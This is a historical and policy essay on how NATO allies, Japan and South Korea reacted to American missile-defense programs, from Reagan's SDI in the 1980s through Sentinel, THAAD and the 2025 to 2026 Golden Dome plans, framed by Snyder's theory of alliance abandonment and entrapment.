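No NATO government campaigned against SDI, and Britain, West Germany and Italy signed agreements to work on it, although European governments had reasons to oppose it openly. The program might loosen America's tie to them, and if the Soviet Union built its own shield in response, the British and French nuclear forces might become useless. Besides fearing decoupling, the governments were angry that Washington had not consulted them, they hoped for arms control, and their companies wanted American research money.

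Hughes divides the allied reaction into four phases. Governments were shocked from March 1983 to April 1984, then cautiously supported the research until the fall of 1985. They became alarmed in 1986, when American officials talked of early deployment and Reagan talked at Reykjavik of abolishing ballistic missiles. From December 1986 they increasingly expected the program to fade away. Hughes served at the American mission to NATO from 1984 to 1987, in a group that answered European objections to SDI. He knew what ambassadors were telling one another in private, but he was also a US Air Force officer whose job included defending the program, and he gets some dates wrong.

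### The surprise of March 1983

Hughes describes how NATO members were expected to discuss large proposals with one another well before announcing them. Reagan did not do this before his speech proposing missile defense. Thatcher apparently knew something in advance about the missile defense passage, and a few governments had short notice of the speech, but nobody asked the allies for their views. General Bernard Rogers, the American who commanded NATO's forces in Europe, said publicly that the consultation had been perfunctory. Reagan's own State and Defense departments had not been consulted much more than the allies.

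The timing made it worse, because several governments were about to accept new American missiles on their territory despite large protests. They had been telling churches and peace movements that nuclear deterrence was sound and moral. Then Reagan called reliance on retaliation "a sad commentary on the human condition". Some Europeans complained that he had joined the pacifists. Paul Nitze was still answering the complaint in December 1985, when he told an institute for theology and peace in Bonn that threatening retaliation was moral as long as no alternative existed.

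From early 1985 American negotiators, generals and cabinet members briefed the allies constantly, and Hughes thinks European governments received many more briefings than they admitted. The briefings helped, but the complaints returned whenever Washington changed course. Each time, the governments objected to the new course as well as to hearing about it late, so the surprise was not their main complaint.

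### Camp David, 22 December 1984

Thatcher met Reagan at Camp David a few days after she had received Mikhail Gorbachev, then a rising member of the Soviet leadership. According to the White House's *Thatcher-Reagan meeting at Camp David* (1984), a secret record declassified in 2000, she told Reagan that she had defended American research to Gorbachev. She then questioned the program at length. Even if a shield worked 95 percent of the time, she said, more than 60 million people would still die. She asked whether a perfect defense could exist, and was not convinced of the need to deploy a system that later inventions might defeat. The British note of the day, *Record of a Meeting between the Prime Minister and President Reagan* (1984), also has her saying, before their advisers joined them, that such a system would be too easy to "neutralise or overwhelm", a remark the American note-taker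 left out.

Her main concern was to keep nuclear deterrence, which she credited with forty years of peace in Europe. She said that abolishing nuclear weapons would make conventional, chemical or biological war more likely. She also worried that the Soviet Union would build more missiles or find an excuse to walk out of the arms talks in Geneva, and she mentioned the claim that SDI might provoke a Soviet first strike.

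Little of this resembles the decoupling argument. Thatcher did not complain that the shield would protect Americans and leave Europeans exposed, or that a safer America would be a less reliable ally. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, raised the matter himself by assuring her that any system would defend the allies too. She replied by asking whether it would work against cruise missiles. She may have thought it tactless to tell a president that she preferred his country exposed, and her worry about "SDI's impact on deterrence" may have included decoupling. But she was blunt about everything else, so the omission is some evidence that decoupling was not her main concern.

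While the leaders ate lunch, their staffs settled a short statement for her to read to the press. It contained four points:

1. The United States and the West aim to maintain a balance, taking account of Soviet developments, and do not seek superiority.
2. In view of treaty obligations, any deployment that results from SDI would be a matter for negotiation.
3. The overall aim is to enhance deterrence and not to undercut it.
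4. East-West negotiations should aim for security with fewer offensive weapons on both sides.

Reagan agreed and hoped that the points would "quell reports of disagreement between us". Thatcher reported them to Parliament in January 1985, and according to Hughes, NATO came to treat them as authoritative, with Thatcher as their interpreter. Kohl later got similar language from Reagan. Hughes thinks Washington may not have noticed how much she had gained. She had endorsed a research program that was going ahead anyway, and in return she could tell Parliament that nothing would happen for a long time. This helped her because her government was buying Trident missiles while Reagan spoke of making such weapons obsolete.

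The second point was the most valuable to Europeans and the least clear, because it left open what would happen if the negotiations failed. Healey told the Commons in May 1985 that Caspar Weinberger, the American defense secretary, kept saying the United States would not negotiate over deployment if the system proved feasible. Howe replied that the Americans had repeated their commitment many times (Hansard, 1985). Both men were probably right, since Reagan's officials disagreed with one another.

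### Howe's speech and Perle's reply

Thatcher's government was also divided. Reagan had offered her a personal briefing on SDI from his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, and according to *Thatcher kept FCO officials in the dark over Reagan security briefing* (Owen, 2016), she left senior Foreign Office officials out of it. The Foreign Office was more openly skeptical than she was. On 14 March 1985 she told Parliament that the American program was "clearly necessary in order to balance Soviet efforts" (Hansard, 1985). The next day her foreign secretary publicly raised most of the objections to it.

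Howe was speaking at the Royal United Services Institute, a military research institute in London. He warned that a partly effective shield might become a new Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army bypassed in 1940, because an enemy could get around it with simpler and cheaper weapons. He asked whether the hundreds of billions of dollars it might cost would buy more deterrence elsewhere, and he endorsed Nitze's two tests for deployment. He also wanted the American guarantee to be stronger from the start of the process. With that request he came closer than any other senior British minister to raising decoupling in public, but he never argued that America should remain exposed.

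The Christian Science Monitor reported that Thatcher had cleared Howe's speech, and Hughes finds it unbelievable that she had not. Her remark and the speech fit a single policy of supporting the research while doubting the deployment. Other governments shared Howe's qualms and were glad that he had spoken first, because they thought Washington was less likely to suspect Britain of disloyalty than to suspect West Germany. The Spectator (1985) described a gathering of the British and West German political establishments that month at which nobody would seriously defend SDI. The West German president, Richard von Weizsäcker, drew loud applause for criticizing it. The magazine attributed this to a realistic fear that Soviet diplomats would use the issue to win over West European public opinion.

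Richard Perle counterattacked in the press and at meetings in Britain. *The Times* took his side and called Howe's speech "mealymouthed, muddled in conception, negative, Luddite". Perle answered the fear of decoupling by arguing that the Soviet Union was more likely to believe America's promise to use nuclear weapons for Europe if America was defended. When critics complained about unequal protection, he replied that the United States was trying to build "a dome over the Soviet Union that will keep Soviet missiles in". This fairly described space weapons that would hit missiles during launch, but it did not reassure Europeans who saw SDI as a step toward American isolation. Thatcher and Reagan stayed out of the quarrel and remained friends.

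### Weinberger's invitation

NATO's defense ministers met in Luxembourg on 26 and 27 March 1985. They declared in their communiqué (NATO 1985) that the American research, which kept within the ABM Treaty, was "in NATO's security interest" and should continue. They also welcomed an American invitation to take part.

Weinberger sent the invitation in letters to the allies on 26 March 1985, as the Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Asks Allies to Join Star Wars Effort* reported the next day, though Hughes gives the date as 18 March. He asked the allies to indicate their interest within 60 days, which Europeans called an ultimatum. Perle and General Abrahamson, the head of the program, each took the blame and said that they had only wanted to warn the allies how quickly the research was moving. Hughes suspects that the row was convenient for European governments, since it gave them time to test opinion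 at home and let them show voters that they did not simply obey American deadlines.

The ministers' support was weaker than it looked. The Los Angeles Times' *'Star Wars'* noted that France had not attended and that the British and West Germans were not convinced of the need for anything beyond research. Hughes writes that the United States had "wrenched" the endorsement from its allies and never again got a unanimous one. Denmark and Greece, and sometimes Norway, added footnotes to later communiqués recording their reservations. At Gleneagles in Scotland in October 1986, ministers worked late into the night on a sentence supporting American "exploration of space and defence systems, as is permitted by the ABM Treaty". The comma makes the phrase mean that the treaty permits the exploration, whereas without it the ministers would have supported only as much exploration as the treaty permits.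 Hughes reports that many of them attached a private meaning to the comma.

The invitation was the first thing about SDI that required governments to make a decision at home. West European foreign and defense ministers met in Bonn in April to look for a common reply and did not find one. Each government then answered for itself:

| Country | Answer |
|---|---|
| Norway | May 1985: no agreement between governments, but companies free to bid |
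| France | May 1985: no part for the government, but companies free to bid |
| Britain | 6 December 1985: research agreement |
| West Germany | 27 March 1986: research agreement |
| Israel | 6 May 1986: research agreement |
| Italy | 19 September 1986: research agreement |
| Japan | 21 July 1987: research agreement |

Denmark, the Netherlands and Canada followed Norway's formula, which let a government avoid the political damage of joining while its companies could still earn the money. Australia declined.

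### France and Eureka

President François Mitterrand announced France's refusal to take part in SDI at a summit in Bonn in early May 1985. He instead promoted Eureka, a European high-technology research program that France had presented the month before as a civilian alternative. The French foreign minister, Roland Dumas, called SDI "a vast military program with civilian implications" and Eureka the reverse. French officials were soon discussing military uses for Eureka as well.

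The French objected to SDI on strategic grounds. They had feared decoupling for longer than anyone else, and they doubted that weapons in space would work. Hughes reports that the idea of a protected America beside an unprotected Europe deeply disturbed them. But much of what they said in public was about industry. Mitterrand complained that Europeans would become subcontractors to American companies, and others feared that SDI would lure away Europe's best scientists. American officials replied that their government was the prime contractor, so American companies were subcontractors too, and that scientists would leave only if Europe stayed out.

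Eureka was a modest rival to the American program. Its members paid for their own research and agreed to share the results, and many relabeled projects they were already funding. Britain, West Germany and Italy joined both programs. The United States welcomed Eureka and denied that the two were competing, which left Mitterrand without an opponent. When the conservative Jacques Chirac became prime minister in 1986, he said that France "cannot afford not to be associated" with the American research. France, which had the most reason to fear decoupling, thus ended up close to the Norwegian position.

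### What the allies hoped to earn

*SDI Research*, a Policy Unit adviser's paper for Thatcher, made the commercial case: "Our participation is worth a high price and the Americans expect to pay one". Michael Heseltine, her defense secretary, asked for a guarantee of $1.5 billion in contracts for Britain but did not get it. The Americans insisted that European companies compete for the work, and in 1986 and 1987 the Senate considered an amendment by John Glenn that would have put price penalties on foreign bids.

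By late 1987 the allies had won contracts worth about $125 million. The total reached about $250 million in April 1988 and about $350 million in late 1989. That was less than a quarter of what Heseltine had wanted for Britain alone, and a little over 1 percent of the $26 billion the administration had originally planned to spend on SDI in five years. One of Britain's early contracts was for a study of how to defend a region such as Europe against shorter-range missiles.

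European companies also wanted access to technology, but again expected to be disappointed. Perle was campaigning to keep sensitive technology from leaking to the Soviet Union. A West German contractor told the Wall Street Journal that foreigners would be left with "metal-bending jobs". A foreign ministry official in Bonn said that European economies would not benefit from taking part only where they were already strong. Kohl had his economics ministry negotiate the West German agreement to make it look as civilian as possible. A year later, the Congressional Research Service (1987) studied the agreement's patent provisions and could not tell what legal effect, if any, the agreement had.

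Commercial interest explains why governments signed better than it explains why Thatcher supported the research in the first place. McFarlane later said that an offer of American research money had changed her position, and that she spoke up for SDI before Congress a month afterwards, in February 1985. But she had already told Gorbachev the previous December that she backed the program. According to an article in The Space Review that draws on declassified British papers, her interest dated from the 1970s, when she read reports of Soviet work on laser weapons and concluded that the Soviet Union might "upset the whole" strategic balance. Her private secretary, Charles Powell, recalled that she also hoped the American research would show her what Soviet defenses might be able to do. According to a second article in The Space Review, she also feared that confronting Washington over weapons in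 space would damage intelligence cooperation.

Thatcher's officials were less friendly to the program than she was. Percy Cradock, her foreign affairs adviser, called it "highly speculative" and "horrendously expensive" in a 1984 minute quoted in *Nuclear Divergence between Britain and the United States*. Bateman (2019), in *Revisiting the British reaction to Reagan's Star Wars*, likewise found that the government's public support concealed much private skepticism. Bateman's book *Weapons in Space* (2024) also covers the other allies. As Savranskaya (2025) summarizes its conclusion in *Review Essay 124*, fear of being left behind outweighed opposition to weapons in space, and West European states ended up competing with one another for favorable technology deals.

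### Holding on to the ABM Treaty

The allies were firmest about the ABM Treaty. In the fall of 1985 the Reagan administration began arguing for a "broad" interpretation, under which the treaty allowed the development and testing, even in space, of defenses based on new physical principles, such as lasers, and banned only their deployment. Almost everyone in Europe had understood the treaty to forbid such development and testing. After protests from several governments and another appeal from Thatcher to Reagan, Shultz announced on 14 October that the United States would keep to the narrow interpretation for the time being, while insisting that the broad one was justified. Two weeks later Reagan asked Thatcher to help present a united Western front before his first summit with Gorbachev (*Ronald Reagan to Margaret Thatcher*).

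Lord Carrington, NATO's secretary general, called the line between research and deployment a "firebreak" and tried to reinforce it at every opportunity. The allies had no vote in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which only the superpowers had signed, but it was their best means of influencing American decisions. Any administration that wanted to deploy a large shield would first have to renegotiate the treaty or publicly abandon it.

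It is hard to tell from this which fear mattered most. People who hoped for deep cuts in nuclear weapons had reason to defend the treaty. So did British and French officials who wanted Soviet cities to stay undefended, and anyone afraid of decoupling, because the treaty also kept American cities undefended. The reasons officials gave in private are a better guide. The joint paper that Thatcher's foreign and defense ministers sent her in October 1984 dealt with more than Britain's own nuclear force. It warned that new defenses would undermine the treaty, damage relations with Moscow, harm other arms control, weaken efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and raise the danger of an arms race. In the passage *Nuclear Divergence* quotes, the ministers did not mention a weaker American guarantee. The article does list the loss of shared risk as one of five British disagreements with Reagan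 over SDI, alongside deterrence, arms control, the program's credibility, and the future of Britain's force.

An Italian foreign ministry memorandum, *European participation to the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985), covered the strategic and political effects of joining and described the Soviet reaction as difficult to predict. Governments that thought first of Soviet reactions worried mostly about East-West relations. They worried less that the Soviet Union would think an America protected by missile defense was indifferent to its allies.

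### Reykjavik

In October 1986 Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik and discussed eliminating all ballistic missiles within ten years and, in the longer term, all nuclear weapons. They had not consulted the Europeans, whose defense depended on those weapons. The talks failed because Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI research to the laboratory and Reagan refused. Hughes points out that SDI, which had worried the allies for three years, had prevented an agreement they would have liked far less.

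NATO's defense ministers publicly "fully endorsed" Reagan's "bold attempt" to reach agreements with the Soviet Union, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). In private the allies were close to panic, and American spokesmen made this worse by using "ballistic missiles" and "nuclear weapons" interchangeably. When Thatcher returned to Camp David in November, Reagan confirmed to her that nuclear weapons remained essential to deterrence, that SDI research would continue within the ABM Treaty, and that he would consult the allies closely. British ministers repeated these commitments for months, and NATO's December communiqués contained similar language.

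Reykjavik is the best test of what European leaders feared most. According to the decoupling argument, missile defense would weaken the threat behind the American guarantee by making Americans safe. The proposals at Reykjavik would have weakened it by eliminating the American missiles themselves. Either change would have left Europe facing a larger Soviet army with less nuclear force behind it, but the allies reacted much more sharply to the prospect of losing the missiles. *Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative and transatlantic relations, 1983-86*, a Cambridge doctoral thesis on Britain, France and West Germany, also finds from archival research that Reagan's wish to abolish nuclear weapons disturbed European leaders more than any other aspect of SDI.

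From the fall of 1986, Weinberger and several members of Congress alarmed the allies again by pressing for an early first stage of deployment, which Weinberger later said could begin in 1993 or 1994. American envoys who toured the allied capitals early in 1987 told Reagan, in a report the State Department has since published, that press stories about a decision already made had complicated their consultations. The allies calmed down when Shultz and Weinberger promised that the administration would make no such decision.

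By then the program was losing support in the United States. Budget deficits left no money for early deployment, no presidential candidate in 1988 wanted to campaign for it, and the superpowers were busy with the treaty that removed intermediate-range missiles from Europe. Gorbachev also seemed to offer better relations with the Soviet Union, which SDI could only complicate. Allied governments that had feared what the program might become could now wait for it to shrink.

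### Why governments kept the argument private

European ministers who said publicly that a protected America would abandon Europe might have helped to bring that about. American voters were unlikely to accept that they should stay exposed to attack for Europe's sake, and a senator who wanted to bring the troops home could have quoted any minister who asked voters to do so. The Christian Science Monitor reported in 1985 that Europeans were "timid about speaking up" because they feared provoking anti-European feeling, encouraging a Fortress America, and losing the commercial benefits of SDI.

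The Reagan administration needed money from Congress and did not want Americans to know how weak allied support was, so it stopped pressing for strong endorsements and accepted vague ones. The allies understood this and took advantage of it.

The argument was also awkward inside NATO. If a minister said the American guarantee depended on America's exposure to attack, others could reply that this exposure was why a president might not honor it. Several governments asked for a formal study of what SDI would mean for the alliance's strategy, but Hughes reports that their enthusiasm faded when they realized the study might examine the strategy itself. Carrington steered them into informal talks among ambassadors.

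West Germany came closest to voicing the fear openly, when Chancellor Kohl publicly warned against "zones of different security". Such zones could be avoided either by protecting Europe as well or by leaving America exposed too, but a chancellor could safely ask only for Europe's protection.

According to Hughes, the allies' separate dealings with Washington gradually produced a set of informal guidelines for the Americans:

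- Do not question flexible response until there is a reasonable alternative.
- Do not start an arms race in offensive and defensive weapons.
- Use SDI as leverage for deep cuts in offensive weapons.
- Preserve the ABM Treaty as it is.
- Do nothing to upset the stability between the superpowers.

European ministers often said most of this in public, though they avoided publicly suggesting that Reagan trade SDI away. The guideline on stability also reflected a wish they kept private, that America be vulnerable enough to stay coupled to Europe but not so vulnerable that it doubted its commitments. They never had to defend this wish in public, because the United States still had no missile shield when Reagan left office in January 1989.

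## How allies reacted to other American missile shields, 1967 to 2026

The United States never deployed the shield that Reagan proposed, so nobody knows how Europeans would have behaved once it protected America. But American governments planned or built several other missile defenses. Some allies were afraid of the consequences, while others asked to take part.

### Snyder's theory and Watts's cases

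Since 2002, American governments have claimed that missile defense strengthens alliances because it makes the United States freer to come to an ally's aid, can protect the ally directly, and gives the two countries something to develop together. In *A Double-Edged Sword* (2020), Watts, a US Navy officer, checked this claim against the record and found that some defenses had reassured allies and others had made them doubt the United States.

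To explain the difference, he adapted a theory by the American political scientist Glenn Snyder. Snyder held that every ally has to balance the fear of abandonment against the fear of entrapment, because reducing one danger tends to increase the other. A country that ties itself closely to its partner is harder to desert but easier to drag along, while one that keeps its distance may find itself alone. Snyder thought three things determined which fear an ally would feel, and Watts applied each of them to missile defense:

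- Interests: Snyder asked whether the partners want the same things and face the same opponent. Watts asks whether they see the same missile threat. An ally that does not believe in the threat may wonder what the shield is really for.
- Dependence: Snyder expected a country to fear abandonment if it needs its partner much more than its partner needs it. Watts also looks at vulnerability, because a shield that covers only the patron leaves the ally relatively more exposed.
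- Commitment: Snyder looked at what the alliance promises and whether the partner seems likely to keep its word. Watts treats the shield as part of the evidence. American interceptors on an ally's soil suggest that the United States means to stay, whereas more interceptors at home and fewer troops abroad suggest the opposite.

Watts compared Japan and NATO in the late 1960s, then Japan, South Korea and NATO after 2001.

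### Sentinel, 1967

On 18 September 1967 Robert McNamara announced Sentinel, a "thin" defense of American territory against a small number of Chinese long-range missiles. China had none yet, but American analysts expected it to have a few by 1975. Sentinel would have placed nuclear-armed interceptors at sixteen sites and cost more than $5 billion. McNamara rejected a larger shield against the Soviet Union, which already had more than 200 intercontinental missiles and could always add more warheads than the United States had interceptors.

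Sentinel would not have covered any ally. American officials thought it was too expensive and complicated for other countries, and that allies so close to the enemy would have too little time to use it. They also worried that an ally might convert the interceptors into nuclear missiles of its own. A 1965 State Department study reached no conclusion on whether allies would take such a shield as a sign of American resolve or withdrawal. In May 1967 the Joint Chiefs of Staff correctly predicted that it would interest Japan and "unnerve NATO".

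Japanese and American officials had been discussing China's nuclear weapons since November 1965. Japan's defense officials asked for data to plan their own missile defenses, though these would have put nuclear warheads on Japanese soil, and the Americans discouraged them. In May 1967 the American ambassador briefed two Japanese vice-ministers in such detail that an American officer at the meeting was "amazed". Nobuhiko Ushiba, the vice-minister from the foreign ministry, said that an American shield would make the American deterrent more credible. When the ambassador asked that August what else would help, Ushiba told him "We believe your words" and said that repeated assurances mattered more than any missile defense.

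Ushiba had reason to be polite to the United States, which protected Japan. In a report written for the Japanese government between 1968 and 1970, experts warned that Chinese nuclear weapons could weaken the American guarantee, but concluded that Japan had no better alternative. Still, his view made strategic sense. China could not yet strike the United States, and a thin shield might have kept American cities fairly safe from it for some years. A president defending Japan against China would then have had little to fear at home. This was the most favorable case for the argument that a safer protector is more dependable, and even here the Japanese thought the shield mattered only a little.

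West Europeans reacted badly. The British Foreign Office saw no immediate prospect of a nuclear war with China, and the British analyst Laurence Martin called American fears of China "hysterical and dangerous". Some Europeans suspected that China was a pretext for a shield against the Soviet Union. Others believed the official explanation but expected voters to demand a larger system once a small one existed. Helmut Schmidt, then a parliamentary leader of the West German Social Democrats, opposed missile defenses for either superpower. According to an American intelligence report of 1967, he thought each superpower might come to prefer defending itself to defending its allies, and that both NATO and the Warsaw Pact would rapidly erode.

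Washington made matters worse by consulting its NATO allies only days before the announcement, except for Britain, which it had talked to in 1966. Yost reports that this caused considerable resentment, partly because the allies thought the United States had broken its obligations to NATO's Nuclear Planning Group. Meanwhile, new missiles that could be fired from America or from submarines were reducing the need for the American nuclear weapons in Europe that had reassured the allies.

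Sentinel as designed would have left Americans almost as exposed to Soviet missiles as before, so it could not have decoupled America from a European war. The Europeans who feared abandonment were reacting to a larger American shield that might follow, and to a Soviet one. In 1969 the United States replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, meant mainly to protect its retaliatory forces but also to defend the country against small attacks, including Soviet ones. Safeguard was therefore more relevant to the conflict Europeans cared about, yet Yost found that the Nuclear Planning Group took relatively little notice. He suggests that the allies expected arms talks to limit missile defenses soon and saw long-range forces as mainly an American responsibility. If so, the prospect of a treaty reassured them more than the shield's design did.

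### Defenses after the ABM Treaty

President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. He was worried about countries that might build a few long-range missiles, such as North Korea and Iran. The United States later deployed 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to protect its own territory. Watts calculates that they could deal with about ten to twenty missiles if the defenders fired two to four at each. Russia has around 500 launchers that can deliver nuclear warheads to the United States, according to Horovitz and Süß's 2025 paper for the German institute SWP, *‘Golden Dome’ and the Illusory Promise of Invulnerability*. Americans therefore remained exposed to a Russian attack.

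European governments doubted that missiles from North Korea or Iran were an urgent threat and worried more about terrorism and the Balkans. In 2006 the Bush administration proposed a third interceptor site, with ten interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic, to stop future Iranian missiles aimed at the United States and part of Western Europe. Both host governments wanted the site because an attack on them would then also hit American troops. Other allies were wary because the interceptors could not have protected NATO's southeastern members, who were closest to Iran, and because Washington had negotiated with the hosts without going through the alliance.

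In 2009 President Barack Obama replaced this plan with the European Phased Adaptive Approach, which used ships and land bases in Romania and Poland to stop shorter-range missiles that could reach Europe, a threat European governments found easier to believe in. In 2010 NATO's leaders agreed to develop a missile defense for all of the alliance's people and territory, which they had refused to do in 1968. Watts counts this as a success for shared defenses, though he notes that Russia had objected strongly to the Polish interceptors and that many allies wanted better relations with Moscow. The new plan also did little to protect the United States itself, so Europeans could support it without deciding whether a safer America would still fight for them.

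Japan had been content with a shield it could not share, but it became nervous when it had the chance to join one. China fired missiles near Taiwan in 1996 and North Korea tested missiles in 1998, so the Japanese government saw the danger. But modern defenses rely on shared radar data, and Japanese officials feared that a linked system would draw Japan into a war over Taiwan or Korea. When Japan announced in 2003 that it would acquire missile defenses, it stressed that they would protect only Japan and rely on its own sensors and judgment. Japan became less cautious as the missile threat grew. By 2016 the two countries were sharing data in real time and developing an interceptor together, and two American radars in Japan helped defend both countries.

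South Korea had a similar fear and more reason for it. It declined to join American missile defense efforts in 1999, partly to avoid damaging relations with China, and began building a separate system in 2006. It later agreed to host a THAAD battery, an American system that intercepts shorter-range missiles near the end of their flight, and allowed the United States to complete the deployment after North Korea's missile tests in 2017. China argued that the battery's radar also helped defend the American homeland and weakened China's small nuclear force. It retaliated with unofficial sanctions, including boycotts of Korean bands and cuts in tourism. South Koreans were also reluctant to join a network that included Japan, their former colonial ruler. President Trump's threats against North Korea and reports that Washington was planning a limited strike may have added to the fear of entrapment.

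### What separated the calm cases from the anxious ones

| Case | Did the ally see the same threat? | Was the ally covered? | Other American signals | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Sentinel | Yes, from China | No | Early and detailed briefings | Mild reassurance |
| NATO in Europe, Sentinel | No | No | Last-minute consultation, less need for nuclear weapons in Europe | Fear of abandonment |
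| Most of NATO, 2006 plan | No | Partly | Talks with the host countries only | Fear of abandonment |
| NATO, 2009 plan | Mostly | Yes, in the full plan | Ships and bases in Europe | Acceptance |
| Japan after 2003 | Yes, increasingly | Yes | American ships and radars in Japan | Fear of entrapment, then close cooperation |
| South Korea, THAAD | Yes for North Korea, no for China | Partly | Threats of war, and later doubts about the alliance | Fear of entrapment |

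Watts gives the most weight to whether the ally saw the same threat as the United States. This fits the table well, but agreement about a threat may result from trust as well as cause it. European governments that already doubted Washington had less reason to accept its warnings about China or Iran. Six cases in which several conditions changed together cannot show which condition mattered most.

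Whether a shield covered an ally helps to explain what the anxious allies feared. Those left wholly or partly outside a shield worried that the United States would desert them, and those linked to one worried about being drawn into someone else's quarrel. This is the trade-off Snyder described, and it means that covering the allies, the remedy many Europeans wanted in the 1980s, might have replaced one fear with the other. Coverage does not explain whether an ally was anxious, since Japan was calm without it in 1967 and South Korea was anxious with it in 2017.

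None of these shields made Americans safe from the enemy that most threatened the allies who feared abandonment. The cases are therefore good evidence of how allies interpret American decisions, but not of what a president would do with a shield that worked against the Soviet Union or Russia.

### Golden Dome, 2025 to 2026

Golden Dome is the first American program since SDI that openly aims at such a shield. As late as October 2022, the Biden administration's missile defense review said that existing defenses were not designed to stop a Russian or Chinese attack and could not do so. In January 2025 President Trump ordered plans to defend the American homeland against all kinds of missile attack, whether from small states or major nuclear powers. The order, published on the government's GovInfo site, called for a list of places to protect from a countervalue attack, meaning one on cities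 and industry.

The White House's original order, *The Iron Dome for America*, treated the defense of allies separately. It required a later review of how to improve the defense of allied territory, troops and populations and how to supply allies with more American systems. Europe would get help with regional defenses while the United States built a much larger shield for itself.

Trump first put the cost of Golden Dome at $175 billion and promised to finish it by the end of his term in January 2029. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, raised the estimate to $185 billion in March 2026. In May the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The estimates differ partly because Guetlein's covers ten years of a design he has kept largely secret, while the CBO had to devise its own system to meet the order's requirements. More than half of the CBO's total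 would pay for interceptors in orbit. The CBO assumed 7,800 satellites that would each last five years, so the United States would have to replace nearly 1,600 of them every year, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*. Even that system would probably fail to stop an all-out attack, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says* (2026).

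By the fall of 2026 the Pentagon had narrowed its immediate aims. Guetlein said on 17 September that the version due in 2028 would combine existing weapons to stop a "coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A decapitation attack is a surprise strike on a country's leaders. More advanced technology would follow by 2035. Twelve companies working on space-based interceptors had passed a first round of ground tests, and flight tests were to begin in 2027. In April Guetlein had said he would not build these interceptors if they were too expensive or too hard to mass-produce.

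Money was the most pressing problem. Congress had provided nearly $25 billion in 2025, but the administration asked for most of the 2027 money through a one-time bill that Senate leaders thought unlikely to pass. Guetlein warned in August that the program was in danger. In November the Senate's defense appropriators proposed adding $9.4 billion to the regular request of almost $400 million, criticized the reliance on one-time funding, and asked for an independent cost estimate, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). Guetlein's deputy, Marcia Holmes, said work for 2028 was on course.

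The 2028 version looks much more like the limited defenses of the past two decades than the shield Reagan proposed. It would leave American cities open to a large Russian attack, so it would not remove the shared danger that many Europeans have relied on. Protecting the president from a surprise attack might even help Europe, since the American guarantee depends on someone surviving to carry it out. The decoupling argument is strong only for the version planned for 2035, and only if that version works.

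### European views of Golden Dome

In *Les fausses promesses du Golden Dome*, a study for the French institute IFRI, Wohrer and Fayet (2026) argue that Golden Dome calls NATO's extended deterrence into question. Like the European critics of SDI, they hold that the American guarantee depends on the United States remaining partly vulnerable, and that an "isolationist" shield casts doubt on Washington's willingness to put itself at risk for its allies. They also see Golden Dome as part of a wider American turn toward the Western Hemisphere.

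Wohrer and Fayet think the American guarantee rests on American vulnerability, but they also call total protection of American territory largely an illusion. A shield that cannot protect Americans from Russia cannot remove that vulnerability. Their argument is stronger as a judgment about American intentions, because a president who spends heavily on a homeland shield may be showing that he cares less about allies, whether or not the shield works. But they also point out that the United States attacked Iran in the summer of 2025 and again in March 2026, which does not suggest a country retreating behind its defenses.

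Like Johan Holst in 1969, Horovitz and Süß think that better American defenses could weaken a Russian attempt at nuclear blackmail during a war in Europe. American satellites might also give European interceptors earlier warning and better aim, if Washington shared the data quickly, and Russia might have to divert money from its army to countermeasures. But they also think Golden Dome could take money from conventional forces and from the American presence on NATO's eastern flank, and could encourage Russia and China to put more weapons in space. They doubt that a shield could reliably stop hundreds of Russian and Chinese missiles, which they think would probably take tens of thousands of satellites.

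They also point out that two common objections cannot both be right. The shield may be dangerous in a crisis if it works well enough to threaten Russia's ability to retaliate, but it has little effect on stability if Russia can defeat it with cheap countermeasures. They conclude that for Europe the risks outweigh the uncertain benefits. Even so, they advise governments to raise their concerns in private, avoid an open confrontation and keep building European defenses. Most allied governments treated Reagan in much the same way.

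In *America's 'Golden Dome'*, a commentary in Defense Daily, Ruhle urges Europeans to withhold their criticism altogether. Ruhle, who worked on NATO's international staff for more than 30 years, argues that a shield makes military engagement abroad less risky for America, which makes its nuclear guarantee more credible and helps it maintain alliances. He calls missile defense an investment in "American internationalism". He also argues that Europeans can hardly object to a shield for Americans while they rely on missile defenses themselves.

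Ruhle is right that European attitudes have changed. About 20 European countries have joined the European Sky Shield Initiative, which Germany launched in 2022 to buy air and missile defenses together. But his central claim, like that of the minister whom Perle quoted in 1984, assumes that a president would use a safer position to help the allies. European doubts in 2026 were largely about whether a president would do so.

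Wohrer and Fayet report that the expected growth of Russian and Chinese missile defenses was the main justification for the increase in France's nuclear arsenal that the French president announced on 2 March 2026. He drew a parallel with Golden Dome but did not criticize it. The fear that a Soviet shield would make small nuclear forces useless has therefore continued after the Soviet Union's collapse, now directed at Russia and China, and it has affected French policy more visibly than the fear of an American shield.

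### The shield, the troops and Greenland

European doubts about the United States grew while Golden Dome was still mostly a plan. The unfinished shield could not yet have made Americans safer or a president more willing to stay out of a war, so by late 2026 allies were reacting to the program's announcement and to everything else Washington was doing at the time.

The dispute over Greenland did the most obvious damage. In January 2026 Trump tried to take the island from Denmark, a NATO ally, and cited the needs of Golden Dome. Wohrer and Fayet call the shield a pretext. A 1951 agreement already lets the United States build and run military facilities there, and in 2004 the Danish parliament unanimously approved the modernization of an American radar. Many specialists think the shield does not need the island at all, and warning satellites may make its radar less important. Trump had also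 proposed buying Greenland in 2019, years before Golden Dome. A missile defense would have frightened Europeans much less without the threat to an ally's territory, which would have frightened them on its own.

Troop withdrawals are harder to separate from the shield. Bringing American soldiers home from Europe would weaken the guarantee even if the United States never built another interceptor. But a shield that costs hundreds of billions of dollars could lead to withdrawals by competing for the same money, which is the risk Horovitz and Süß describe. A president might also offer allies a place in the shield as a substitute for troops. Wohrer and Fayet mention this possibility for Japan and South Korea, where it could let Washington show support without sending more soldiers.

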